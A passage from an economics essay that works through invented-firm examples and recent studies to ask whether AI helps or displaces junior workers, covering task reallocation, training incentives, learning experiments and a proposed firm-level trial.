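In this example, a firm's output takes 100 hours of work, 60 by juniors at $21 an hour and 40 by seniors at $30. Each hour of work counts as one task, and the firm needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, so σ is 0. AI automates 15 of the junior tasks. It makes juniors 34 percent faster at their other 45 tasks, close to the gain among the least skilled support agents, and makes seniors 5 percent faster. Juniors now finish their remaining tasks in 33.6 hours.

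AI also makes it worthwhile to give juniors five senior tasks at which, before AI, they were only 60 percent as fast as seniors. Each of these tasks used to cost $30 if a senior did it and $35 if a junior did. With AI, it costs $28.57 for a senior and $26.12 for a junior. Juniors do the five tasks in 6.2 hours. The number of tasks that move to juniors depends on how fast seniors' speed advantage grows. If it grows by 5 percent with each step up in complexity, about five tasks move, but if it grows by 20 percent, only one does.

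| | Junior hours | Senior hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| Displacement | −15.0 | 0 |
| Productivity | −11.4 | −1.7 |
| Reallocation | +6.2 | −5.0 |
| With AI, same output | 39.8 | 33.3 |
| With AI, 20% more output | 47.8 | 40.0 |

If the firm's output then grows by 20 percent, seniors are back at 40 hours, but juniors are still about 20 percent below their starting level. Someone who timed the staff would correctly conclude that AI helps novices most, while someone who counted them would correctly conclude that it replaces novices. The drop for juniors is close to the shortfall in the payroll data only because of the numbers chosen for this example, so the similarity isn't evidence for the model.

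With the same speed-ups and five tasks but no automation, juniors would have 51.0 hours of work at the original output and 61.2 hours after 20 percent growth, slightly more than they had at first. Whether juniors' hours rise or fall therefore depends on how many tasks AI automates and how much output grows.

| Junior tasks automated | Output unchanged | Output up 20% | Output up 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
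| 0 | −15% | +2% | +27% |
| 5 | −21% | −5% | +18% |
| 15 | −34% | −20% | About 0 |
| 30 | −52% | −43% | −28% |

*Change in junior hours in the invented firm.*

With 20 percent growth, juniors lose hours once AI automates more than about one of their 60 tasks. The experiments can't settle the question of substitution because they measure the 34 percent productivity gain, which is the same in every row of the table.

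### How much more customers buy

Output can grow only if customers buy more. AI lowers the invented firm's wage bill by 25 percent for the same output. If labour is its only cost, the software is free and the firm passes on the whole saving, an elasticity of demand of about 0.6 raises output by 20 percent, which is enough for senior hours to recover. Junior hours recover only if output grows by 51 percent, which takes an elasticity of about 1.4. Between 0.6 and 1.4, the firm needs more senior hours and fewer junior hours than before at the same wages, so AI complements experts and substitutes for novices.

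In the simple case with one kind of worker, employment rises if the elasticity of demand is above 1. Here each group has its own threshold, which is higher for the group that loses tasks to automation. Without automation, the firm's costs would fall by only 16 percent, and 20 percent growth would require an elasticity of about 1.1.

Hosseini and Lichtinger leave growth out of their model, so it can't fully explain their findings. If σ is 1 or less and output is fixed, the model implies that senior hours fall too, but senior employment kept rising at the firms that adopted AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that growth in output or changes in wages could explain this. They also cite research covering 2010 to 2023, mostly before generative AI, in which productivity gains led firms to expand employment elsewhere and offset the jobs lost to AI.

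A firm that adopts AI can also grow by taking customers from its rivals. Suppose it cuts its prices, wins a fifth more business and keeps its juniors, while the rivals that lost that business hire fewer juniors. Comparing adopters with other firms would then make AI look better for novices than it is, because some of the lost jobs would be in the comparison group.

Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, likewise argues that the outcome for workers depends on the elasticity of demand and the number of tasks in the job. When AI does most of the work, demand may have to grow many times over to keep everyone employed. According to Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. If the remaining tasks take as long as before, each worker then handles ten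 times as many cases, so customers must buy ten times as much. Demand for software may grow that much, but demand for tax returns hardly could.

### Testing the model on job adverts

Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for displacement and reallocation in 355,013 job adverts from 1,000 firms. They used a language model to identify which of the standard tasks in the O\*NET database each advert called for. Then they compared, separately for junior and senior posts, how common each task was before and after ChatGPT's release, at firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't.

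Tasks more exposed to AI became rarer in adopters' junior adverts. For each standard deviation of extra exposure, growth in a task's share of junior adverts was about 4 percentage points lower at adopters than at other firms. For example, a task that would otherwise have stayed in 20 percent of adverts would be in about 19 percent. The difference in growth between the least and most exposed tasks was 15 to 17 points.

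This evidence is only marginally significant. If AI had no effect, a result this large would still turn up 5 to 10 percent of the time. Exposed tasks did not become rarer in senior adverts, and the difference between junior and senior adverts is about as well supported as the junior result. The comparison holds within occupations, so it doesn't simply reflect adopters recruiting for different kinds of job.

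In the test for reallocation, tasks that had appeared mostly in senior adverts before ChatGPT did not measurably move into junior ones. But the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so a shift into junior adverts as large as the shift out could have gone undetected. Managers can also give juniors harder work without rewriting the advert.

In the model, AI mainly automates junior tasks, but the advert data give this assumption little support. Before ChatGPT, the more exposed tasks were, if anything, slightly more typical of senior adverts, with a correlation of 0.16. This correlation doesn't refute the assumption, because the exposure score counts tasks that AI speeds up as well as tasks it could do alone.

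For more direct evidence, Hosseini and Lichtinger used Anthropic's labels for conversations with Claude during one week in November 2025. Automation made up 52 percent of the use that Anthropic could classify in the third of occupations with the most junior staff, and 40 percent in the third with the most senior staff. The gap is smaller, but remains, when they compare occupations in the same broad field.

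However, people handed over whole tasks about equally often in the most junior occupations (24 percent of conversations) and the most senior (26 percent). The difference arises because people in senior occupations more often refined a piece of work with Claude or asked it to check something. The figures also compare occupations, such as secretaries and managers, whereas the model is about juniors and seniors within a firm.

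### Removing simple tasks or expert ones

In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, a firm can give each task to whoever does it most cheaply. Autor and Thompson (2025) instead assume in *Expertise* that everyone in an occupation must be able to do every task in it that hasn't been automated, so the hardest remaining task determines who qualifies. If automation removes an occupation's simple tasks, the average difficulty of the work rises, fewer people can do the job well and pay goes up. If it removes the expert tasks, more people qualify and pay goes down.

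The main example is two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay rose from about $13 to $18 after inflation. Stock and inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as spotting items priced below a government support level, and were left with counting and stocking. Their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from about $14.30 to $12.40.

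Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations. They rated each task's expertise by how rare and specialised the words in its official description were, then identified the tasks each occupation had gained or lost since 1977. Pay tended to rise and employment to fall, relative to other occupations, in those that lost simple tasks, while the reverse tended to happen in those that lost expert tasks. Separately from this effect, occupations grew when they gained tasks and shrank when they lost them.

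These results concern computers that followed explicit rules. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that there may be fewer accounting clerks because each clerk's output grew faster than demand, rather than because few people qualify for the job.

The argument still gives another reason why novices could become more productive and lose jobs. When AI removes the simple parts of a job, a novice may do every remaining task better than before and still not be good enough to hire. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson write that removing simple tasks "winnows out less expert workers" and raises the value of the expertise that remains.

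Job adverts for software developers fit this account. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, found that vacancies for junior developers fell 14 to 15 percent relative to vacancies for senior ones after ChatGPT's release. Employers also asked for more experience, mostly within the same job titles, and the remaining junior adverts put more weight on problem-solving and communication. But an employer with plenty of applicants can raise its requirements even if the work hasn't become harder, so the higher requirements don't prove that it has.

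### What flat pay implies

The two accounts differ on pay. If firms have less work for novices, novices' pay should tend to fall. If the work has become too hard for most novices, the few who still get hired should earn more. The payroll data show neither pattern, because young workers' base pay has moved in much the same way in exposed and less exposed jobs.

Pay can stay flat despite a large fall in demand if young people have other options. A 23-year-old who can earn $25 an hour in a less exposed occupation won't accept $20 to do bookkeeping, so an accounting firm hires fewer people at $25. Pay can also stay flat if firms avoid offering new recruits less than they paid last year's. In both cases, the fall in demand shows up mostly in headcount.

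A third possibility is that weaker demand pushed starting pay down while employers' higher standards pushed it up, and the two effects cancelled out. Headcount would then have fallen both because demand for novices fell and because fewer of them qualified, and the payroll data can't separate the two causes.

Flat pay is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI has already opened exposed jobs to many more novices. That change should have lowered pay and raised young people's employment, but their employment fell.

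Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2025), in *AI Is Already Eroding Wages*, dispute that pay has been flat. Using career records of 138 million American workers, they compared the 20 percent of firms least exposed to AI with the rest. After ChatGPT's release, starting pay at the more exposed firms fell relative to the least exposed firms, by 6.3 percent for juniors and 5.9 percent for mid-level staff. Senior pay held steady or rose.

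These pay figures are less reliable than payroll records because some come from job adverts, official applications to employ foreign workers and people's own reports, and the rest are estimates from a statistical model. Azar and colleagues found similar declines in official pay data, but those data don't separate juniors from seniors. They also found that exposed firms were hiring less educated juniors and mid-level staff, so average pay could have fallen even if pay hadn't fallen at any given level of education.

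Azar and colleagues' results suggest that AI may affect the two lower ranks differently. Juniors' share of new positions at exposed firms fell by about 4 percent in 2024, and their pay fell too, as we would expect if demand for them fell. The mid-level share rose by about as much, while mid-level workers' pay and education fell, which is what Autor and Thompson predict when a job loses its expert tasks. Azar and colleagues think that faster promotions and juniors applying for mid-level posts made the supply of mid-level workers grow faster than firms' demand for them.

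### The case that novices will gain access to expert work

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, expect AI to help less skilled workers by lowering the skill that a task requires, which they call simplification. For example, a paralegal who can use AI to interpret a contract might compete for work that only lawyers used to get. They used a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979 to estimate how skills affect pay, had language models rate how far AI could simplify, speed up or automate each task, and simulated the result.

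In their middle scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28 percent, and the ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24 percent. Automation and faster work produce most of the rise in average wages, and simplification produces most of the fall in inequality. The occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative pay falls most, because simpler work attracts more competitors. Autor and Thompson's inventory clerks follow the same pattern.

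Those figures assume that everyone adopts AI. When Althoff and Reichardt add the cost of adopting it, which is highest for less skilled workers, the fall in inequality shrinks to 15 percent and the rise in average wages to 0.3 percent. People in the model also build up less skill over their careers, because they learn by doing tasks slightly too hard for them.

The forecast has two weaknesses as evidence about novices and experts. Its less skilled workers aren't necessarily new to their jobs, since they can include a 50-year-old with weak verbal skills. The model also lets workers enter any occupation at a wage equal to what they produce, so no employer turns an applicant away. It can show whether novices would be worth hiring at some wage, but the payroll evidence suggests that employers cut hiring without changing starting pay.

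In other models, too, AI can either raise or lower pay. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, describe how AI raises pay by making workers more productive but lowers it by making their expertise less scarce. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, estimate that moderate exposure to AI benefits workers on average while high exposure harms them, and that low earners gain more than high earners.

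Novices may well gain access to expert work eventually, but the job adverts that Hosseini and Lichtinger studied show little sign of it so far. Firms can stop advertising for a simple task within weeks, but they probably take longer to trust a beginner with a senior colleague's work. The losses to novices could therefore come years before any gains, in which case the early hiring data would be a poor guide to the long run.

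### Jobs that firms cannot freely split

A firm can replace a novice one task at a time only if it can separate the tasks. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so one badly done task spoils the whole job. When AI takes over one task, the worker has more time to do the rest well.

Suppose a job has five tasks and a ten-hour day, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the output is the five qualities multiplied together. With two hours on each task, the output is worth 2⁵, or 32. If AI does one task at the same quality, the worker can spend two and a half hours on each of the other four, and the output is worth 2 × 2.5⁴, or about 78. A count of exposed tasks would suggest that the employer needs a fifth less labour, yet the worker now produces more than twice as much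 value a day. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way.

In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) distinguish jobs by how hard it is to separate a task from the rest of the job. In a weak bundle, separation is easy, so AI takes over the task and the job shrinks. Workers can then be worse off if demand for the product is inelastic enough. In a strong bundle, AI helps with the task but the person still does the whole job.

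Garicano writes in *The task is not the job* that a bundle is stronger when customers' needs are hard to predict, when doing one task makes someone better at another, or when it's hard to tell whose work caused a mistake. Customer support partly meets the first condition. A call about a simple fault can turn into a dispute about the account, and a manager at a Chinese support company told one of Garicano's co-authors that switching back and forth between AI and people would cost too much.

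Travel agents had a weak bundle. Once customers could book flights and hotels online, agencies lost most of that work, and the number of agents is now more than 60 percent below its dot-com peak. The agents who remain plan complicated trips, and average weekly pay at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. As with accounting clerks, pay rose for the workers who remained while the number of jobs fell sharply.

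If firms can't freely split jobs, both displacement and reallocation should be weaker than in Hosseini and Lichtinger's model. A firm with one junior can't cut its junior headcount by a quarter when AI automates a quarter of the junior's work. It also can't easily give a junior the simplest part of a senior's job, which might explain why senior tasks haven't measurably moved into junior job adverts.

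However, a strong bundle protects a kind of job better than it protects the number of people who do it. A firm with 60 juniors who all do the same mix of tasks can keep that mix unchanged and still replace fewer of the juniors who leave, because each remaining junior has time for more cases. The number of juniors holds steady only if the time saved goes into better work that customers will pay for, as in Gans and Goldfarb's model, or if demand grows enough.

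Splitting may also happen suddenly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) found that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring steps. If a junior's work consists of several such steps in a row, a firm may gain little from automating one of them but a lot from automating them all. The share of junior tasks that AI automates could then jump rather than rise smoothly, and that share largely determines the result in the worked example.

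Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, also shows that keeping a bundle together can preserve the top job while eliminating the job of the less expert worker who used to do the automated task. Suppose a law partner relied on a junior to summarise documents. If AI writes the summaries and the partner must read them anyway to advise the client, the partner's job is a strong bundle and the junior's isn't. Garicano doubts that AI will eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, as Amodei has warned it could, but agrees that it is disrupting junior career ladders.

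## Accounting for training and for firms' expectations

A firm that hires a 23-year-old accountant pays partly for this year's work and partly for the experienced accountant it hopes to have in five years. The experiments and the task model deal only with this year's work. AI could make novices more productive today and still make them a worse investment if it slows their learning or lowers the value of the experts they would become.

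### What a junior is worth to a firm

Lambert and Schindler use a short equation to explain how remote work might reduce junior hiring, and it can be applied to AI as well:

*J* = (*y* − *w* + *λS*) / (*r* + *λ* + *q*)

*J* is what one more junior is worth to the firm, counting the chance that they become a senior, and *S* is what a senior is worth. The junior produces output worth *y* a year, minus the value of the time senior colleagues spend on them, and earns a wage of *w*. Each year, juniors become seniors at rate *λ* and quit at rate *q*. The interest rate is *r*. The equation assumes all of these stay the same from year to year.

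Suppose a junior costs $10,000 a year more than they produce, the learning rate is 0.25, a senior is worth $100,000, the interest rate is 0.05 and the quit rate is 0.20. In thousands of dollars, the junior is worth (−10 + 0.25 × 100) / (0.05 + 0.25 + 0.20) = 30. If they could never become a senior, they would be worth −$40,000 and no firm would hire them.

Suppose AI makes the junior more productive and cuts the yearly loss to 4, raising the junior's value to 42. In Lambert and Schindler's model, each extra hire costs more to recruit than the last, and the number of juniors a firm hires is proportional to what a junior is worth, so the firm would hire 40 percent more juniors. But if AI also lowers the learning rate to 0.15, the junior's value falls to 27.5, and the firm hires 8 percent fewer juniors than it did before AI, even though each one produces more.

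| Yearly loss on a junior | Learning rate 0.15 | Learning rate 0.25 | Learning rate 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5 | 30 | 41.7 |
| 4 | 27.5 | 42 | 51.7 |

*Value of a junior to the invented firm, in thousands of dollars.*

AI would exactly cancel the productivity gain if it slowed learning by about a third, so that becoming a senior took six years on average instead of four. A larger productivity gain would take a greater slowdown to cancel. If AI turned the loss of 10 into a profit of 8, the junior would be worth 57.5 even with the slower learning. This assumes that the firm can use the extra output, which the task model gives reason to doubt.

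Faster learning raises a junior's value only if a senior is worth more to the firm than a junior, and that depends on how long seniors stay. In the same model, a senior's value is their yearly surplus (output minus wage) divided by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which seniors quit. A surplus of 15 and a quit rate of 0.10 give the value of 100 used above. If rivals start poaching seniors and the quit rate rises to 0.25, a senior's value falls to 50 and the original junior's from 30 to 5.

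### Routine work as payment for training

The economist Gary Becker argued that firms won't pay to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because rivals can hire the trained worker away. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano explains that employers get around this by giving juniors work that brings in money while they learn, recovering the cost of training before anyone can leave. A law firm, for example, can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts.

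If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income. Garicano and Rayo model the effect on the bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. Rayo says in Kim's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing". But AI can also make fully trained people more productive, which gives a junior more to learn and makes an advanced trainee more profitable.

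Which effect is larger depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above Euler's number (about 2.72), training juniors is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

A simplified version of the argument shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces $300,000 a year, the interest rate is 10 percent, and a junior is paid only living costs, which we can ignore. A junior who knows enough to produce $100,000 a year could leave and earn that elsewhere. To keep them for another year without pay, the firm must teach them enough to raise their earning power by about 10 percent, because an extra $10,000 a year for the rest of a long career is worth about $100,000 now.

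The junior's output therefore grows by about 10 percent a year until they know everything and leave. The firm still has to choose how much to teach at the start. If it teaches too little, the junior produces almost nothing for years, but if it teaches too much, it has little left to offer in exchange for unpaid work. The firm profits most when the junior starts at an output of $300,000/*e*, or about $110,000, which makes the training last ten years.

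AI interferes with training only if it can already do the work a junior can do at the start. In that case, a junior is useful to the firm only once they know more than AI does, so the firm has to teach them up to that level straight away and gets nothing in return.

| Trained lawyer's yearly output | Output needed to beat AI | Ratio | Length of training | Value of the junior's work to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
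| $300,000 | No AI | – | 10 years | $1.10 million |
| $300,000 | $200,000 | 1.5 | 4.1 years | $0.81 million |
| $300,000 | $250,000 | 1.2 | 1.8 years | $0.46 million |
| $600,000 | $200,000 | 3.0 | 10 years | $2.21 million |
| $600,000 | $300,000 | 2.0 | 6.9 years | $2.08 million |

*Invented numbers. The last column values future work at today's prices, using the 10 percent interest rate.*

In the second and third rows, AI has improved at junior work without helping experts, and the firm's gain from training shrinks toward zero. *Training in the Age of AI* warns of "wholesale career collapse" in this case. In the last row, the ratio is only 2, well below the threshold of *e*, yet training is nearly twice as profitable as it was before AI because experts have become so much more productive. A ratio above *e* is therefore sufficient but not necessary for training to remain profitable.

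Nobody seems likely to measure the ratio for a whole profession soon. Kim suggests that a firm could estimate its own ratio by comparing what a highly trained person produces with AI's help to what AI produces alone. Both outputs increase as models improve, and it isn't obvious which increases faster.

The theory may help explain why young workers' base pay has stayed flat while their employment has fallen. If juniors' routine work loses value, they would have to accept lower pay for firms to gain from training them. Juniors who have to pay rent can't accept very low wages, so firms hire fewer of them instead.

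### Who novices learn from

A novice can keep a job but lose training, and employment figures don't measure that loss. In the model in Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), novices pick up tacit knowledge by working beside an expert and become as skilled as that expert. The model shows that automation can slow economic growth for decades without reducing the number of entry-level jobs.

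In a simple example, there are 100 experts and 100 novices, and each project needs one expert and four novices. Only the best 25 experts run projects, because there are no novices left for the others. Then machines take over half of the novices' tasks, so each project needs only two novices and 50 experts can run one. Total output goes up and all 100 novices still have work, but half of them now learn from experts ranked 26th to 50th. If the best 25 experts have an average skill of 100 and the next 25 have an average of 80, the next generation will average 90 instead of 100, and will pass on less skill to the generation after it.

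The displaced novices would be willing to pay to stay with the best experts, since it would raise their earnings for life. They can't, because wages don't go below zero and banks don't accept knowledge as security for a loan. They could offer only their labour in return for training, and the machines have made that labour less useful. Garicano and Rayo rely on the same constraint, but they study a single junior and a single firm, whereas Ide also examines where the juniors go next.

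The result reverses if automation lets the best experts take on more projects. If each of the top 25 could supervise two projects at once, they would again teach all 100 novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, perhaps because current tools save experts too little time, or because people can only pay attention to a limited number of projects. That evidence is thin, consisting of the falls in junior employment found by the payroll study and others like it, and anecdotal reports that some graduates are joining smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them.

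Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, find that cheaper automation raises welfare where workers already learn a lot on the job, but can tip the economy into a "human-capital trap" where they learn little.

Firms might avoid these problems by changing what juniors do. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), another theory paper, argues that once AI covers the codified work, a junior can become an expert only by taking on the firm's hardest tasks and being answerable for them. This visibly lowers the quality of the firm's work. The hiring equation gives a rough limit on the loss a firm should accept. In the example with AI, an employer that can keep the learning rate at 0.25 instead of 0.15 should accept extra mistakes costing up to about $7,000 a year per junior. The theory can't show whether beginners can learn much from work so far above their level.

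### Whether AI speeds up or slows learning

All of these arguments depend on how AI changes the rate at which novices learn, and the experimental evidence is mixed. The customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant worked faster than before even when the assistant was down, so at least some of them seem to have learned from it. Programmers in a more recent trial learned less when they had AI.

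Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, paid 52 programmers to complete two short tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. A random half could ask an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to finish as fast as possible, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points, although Shen and Tamkin report it as 17 percent. A gap this large would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI.

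The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. This is a problem for firms that expect juniors to supervise AI, because much of supervising is finding errors.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant. Those who had it write or debug their code averaged less than 40 percent on the quiz. Those who asked it to explain its code, or asked only about concepts, averaged 65 percent or more. The four people who handed the whole task to the assistant were the quickest, at 19.5 minutes.

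The participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may be people who would have learned more anyway. Each pattern also describes between two and seven people. The results are therefore weak evidence that a firm can protect its juniors' learning by telling them to ask for explanations.

The trial is weaker evidence about novices than its subject suggests, because the participants were new to one library but not to programming. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, and only four had less than four years' experience. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, calls them "mostly junior" in its summary of the study, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers. However, the AI group scored lower at every level of experience, so the result probably isn't limited to experienced programmers.

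A quiz taken within the hour also can't measure what people would remember after a month or how quickly they would become good at their jobs. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with coding agents, which require less thought from the user than a chat does. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it.

The difference between the support desk and the Trio tasks may be due to what the software left people to do. For months, support agents had to read each suggestion, decide whether to use it and then deal with the customer's reply, whereas a programmer could paste in a working answer and move on. In the self-study experiment described in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, where learning was the whole purpose, people with a language model did better on average than people with traditional materials.

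Shen and Tamkin cite two other studies in which the gains from AI disappeared when people no longer had it. Wu and colleagues found that people who wrote better with AI on tasks such as performance reviews did no better on the next task without it. Wiles and colleagues, who compare AI to an exoskeleton, found that consultants with no technical background could do data science with AI but not after it was taken away. Neither finding means that people lost skills they already had. For an employer, though, a worker who produces more without learning more fits the example in which AI reduces the yearly loss and either leaves the learning rate unchanged or lowers it.

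None of these experiments measures the learning rate in the hiring equation, which concerns years of work rather than minutes or months. So slower learning may account for some of the fall in junior hiring, but the evidence doesn't establish that AI slows learning on the job by anywhere near a third.

### Codified and tacit knowledge in the payroll data

If AI replaces what people learn from documents and complements what they learn from practice, young workers' employment should have grown least in occupations that rely on codified knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with two indices. The codified index combines the formal education an occupation requires with its use of taught subjects and activities, such as mathematics, law and analysing data. The tacit index combines required work experience and on-the-job training with skills such as resolving conflicts, coaching others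 and mechanical knowledge.

Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations with a higher codified index, and employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those with a higher tacit index. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, only the result for mid-career and senior workers remains significant.

Required education is the main component of the codified index, so the loss of significance here doesn't refute the idea. But it does mean the index adds little to the evidence on graduate occupations.

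The result on tacit knowledge is more robust, but it concerns experienced workers, and AI may not be the cause. Many skilled trades will score highly on an index that counts mechanical knowledge and on-the-job training, and demand for experienced tradespeople can grow for other reasons, such as a construction boom.

If the tacit result does mean that AI has made experts more valuable, firms should also want more juniors, since juniors become experts. In the original hiring example, each $10,000 increase in a senior's value adds $5,000 to a junior's. Yet firms in the payroll data have hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. Something else must then be outweighing the effect, such as slower learning, the loss of routine work that paid for training, or a belief that the experts' advantage won't last.

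### Cutting hiring before AI can do the work

Hosseini and Lichtinger set out a model to explain why junior employment fell so soon after ChatGPT's release. In the model, a firm hires fewer people now because it expects to need fewer later and dismissing staff is expensive.

The firm plans for two periods. Normally it hires until the last worker's output just covers their wage and recruiting cost. If it expects to dismiss workers in the second period, the last worker's output must also cover the dismissal cost that hiring them now is likely to add. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this extra amount a firing wedge.

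Suppose a junior's wage is $50,000, recruiting costs $5,000 and dismissing someone next year would cost the equivalent of $9,500 today. The cost of hiring a junior rises from $55,000 to $64,500 if the firm expects to dismiss that person next year. If doubling the staff raises output by about 41 percent, the firm will employ 73 juniors instead of 100, even though AI hasn't yet done any of their work.

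This model's weakness is that it assumes nobody quits. Many juniors leave each year, so a firm that expects to need 15 percent fewer of them can often get there by not replacing those who leave. Dismissal costs would matter only if the firm expected a much larger drop, particularly in the United States, where dismissing people is fairly cheap.

Even without dismissal costs, expectations can also affect hiring by changing the value of training. In the first hiring example, if managers come to believe that AI will reduce a senior's value from 100 to 60, a junior's value falls from 30 to 10. But that belief should also reduce senior hiring, and Hosseini and Lichtinger found no break in senior employment at the firms that adopted AI. An expectation that AI will take over only junior work would fit their findings better.

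Several facts are consistent with firms having cut early. Companies began to mention AI more often in calls with investors in the last quarter of 2022. In early 2023, some well-known employers announced hiring changes and gave AI as the reason. IBM, for instance, was going to pause hiring as it planned to replace 7,800 jobs with AI, according to a 2023 Reuters report that Hosseini and Lichtinger cite. And the fall in junior employment came from reduced hiring, which is how a firm would prepare for a change that hasn't happened yet.

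None of this is decisive, and Hosseini and Lichtinger say their data can't test the explanation directly. Firms also cut hiring first when sales are weak or interest rates rise. A company trying to save money may prefer to tell investors it is preparing for AI.

Surveys of employers' plans can be a poor guide to what firms do. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a survey from April 2024 in which 78 percent of 804 American hiring managers expected to lay off recent graduates because of AI. Layoffs on anything like that scale would have raised recorded departures, but departures of young workers in exposed occupations fell in the payroll data, and so did departures of juniors at the firms that adopted AI. The managers may have been describing a general mood, or they may have stopped hiring graduates instead of dismissing them.

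Hosseini and Lichtinger point out that the fall in junior employment may prove temporary if firms overestimated what AI would soon be able to do. In the payroll data, the shortfall for young workers was still growing in June 2026. Firms may still have made the early cuts because of what they expected from AI, since AI improved quickly over the same period. A firm that stopped hiring junior programmers in 2023 because it expected software to write most of their code acted early but predicted correctly. Firms could have first cut junior jobs because they expected AI to do the work, then kept them cut because it could, and the number of young people employed would not show when the reason changed.

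Even if hiring recovered, firms couldn't quickly replace the people they had failed to train. A firm that skipped its graduate intake in 2024 and 2025 will be short of people with four years' experience in 2028 and 2029, and will have to promote others sooner or hire from its rivals. In a model from a 2026 paper by Friebel and colleagues, which Ide cites, the arrival of AI leads to hiring freezes, and the ratio of juniors to seniors then swings back and forth before it settles.

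## Designing a study that would decide the question

Most experiments that randomise access to AI have held staffing fixed, while most studies of staffing have had to rely on firms' own choices about AI. The Alibaba trial shows why a productivity experiment can reveal little about hiring. Ni and colleagues tested the company's assistant for four weeks on 5,940 agents, all with less than a year in the job. Four weeks is too short for a company to change its recruitment plans, and Alibaba gave the assistant to everyone the day after the trial ended, which left no comparison group.

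A longer trial wouldn't show whether AI changes hiring if it still randomised individual workers. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) randomly assigned Copilot licences to workers inside 66 firms, usually for 24 weeks. Each firm had workers with and without licences, so comparing the two groups can't show whether the licences changed how many people the firm hired. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, a registered trial among sales and support staff at a large technology company, measures departures and compares effects by skill and tenure. But it also randomises individuals, so it can't measure the effect on hiring either.

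### Randomising AI and leaving hiring free

A trial that measures hiring has to randomise access to AI by whole firm, or by business unit where units recruit their own staff, because those are the levels at which employers decide how many people to hire.

Few employers in late 2026 would agree to go without AI for years, but they might accept a trial that changes its price. Half the units could pay a tenth of the normal price for AI agents and be given engineers to build the agents into their work. The other half would pay full price but get something of equal value, such as credit for ordinary software, because extra money could itself lead a firm to hire. This design fits the definition of substitution, which concerns how employers respond to better or cheaper AI at given wages. If the units are spread across many labour markets, none of them will have much effect on what young workers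 can earn elsewhere.

The trial could start by repeating the productivity experiments. For three months, only a random half of the workers in each subsidised unit would get the agents, which would show whether novices or experts gain more. Then the whole unit would get them, and researchers would follow its hiring for two to three years, long enough to cover at least two graduate intakes and for some juniors to be promoted. If novices gained most and the same units then hired fewer of them, both findings would come from the same employer, job and tool.

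Besides headcounts, researchers would need data from ticketing systems and code repositories, which can show who does which tasks. With records of applicants, they could tell whether a unit is advertising fewer junior posts or rejecting more candidates. They should record age, previous experience and rank for every hire and departure, so that they can apply the definitions from the payroll and résumé studies to the same people. They should also collect data on total pay, including bonuses, and output by level of experience.

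Randomising units within one company is easier than randomising companies, but it fails if head office sets the graduate intake. A bank that needs fewer juniors in its subsidised branches might send the surplus to the other branches, and each transfer would add two to the measured difference between the groups.

### An experiment on startups

Experiments across firms are sometimes possible, although Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, call them "generally infeasible". Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, ran one with 515 fast-growing startups and included demand for labour as an outcome.

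*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a ten-week programme that gave all the startups access to leading AI models, credit to use them and technical training. A random group also got case studies of firms that had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practices.

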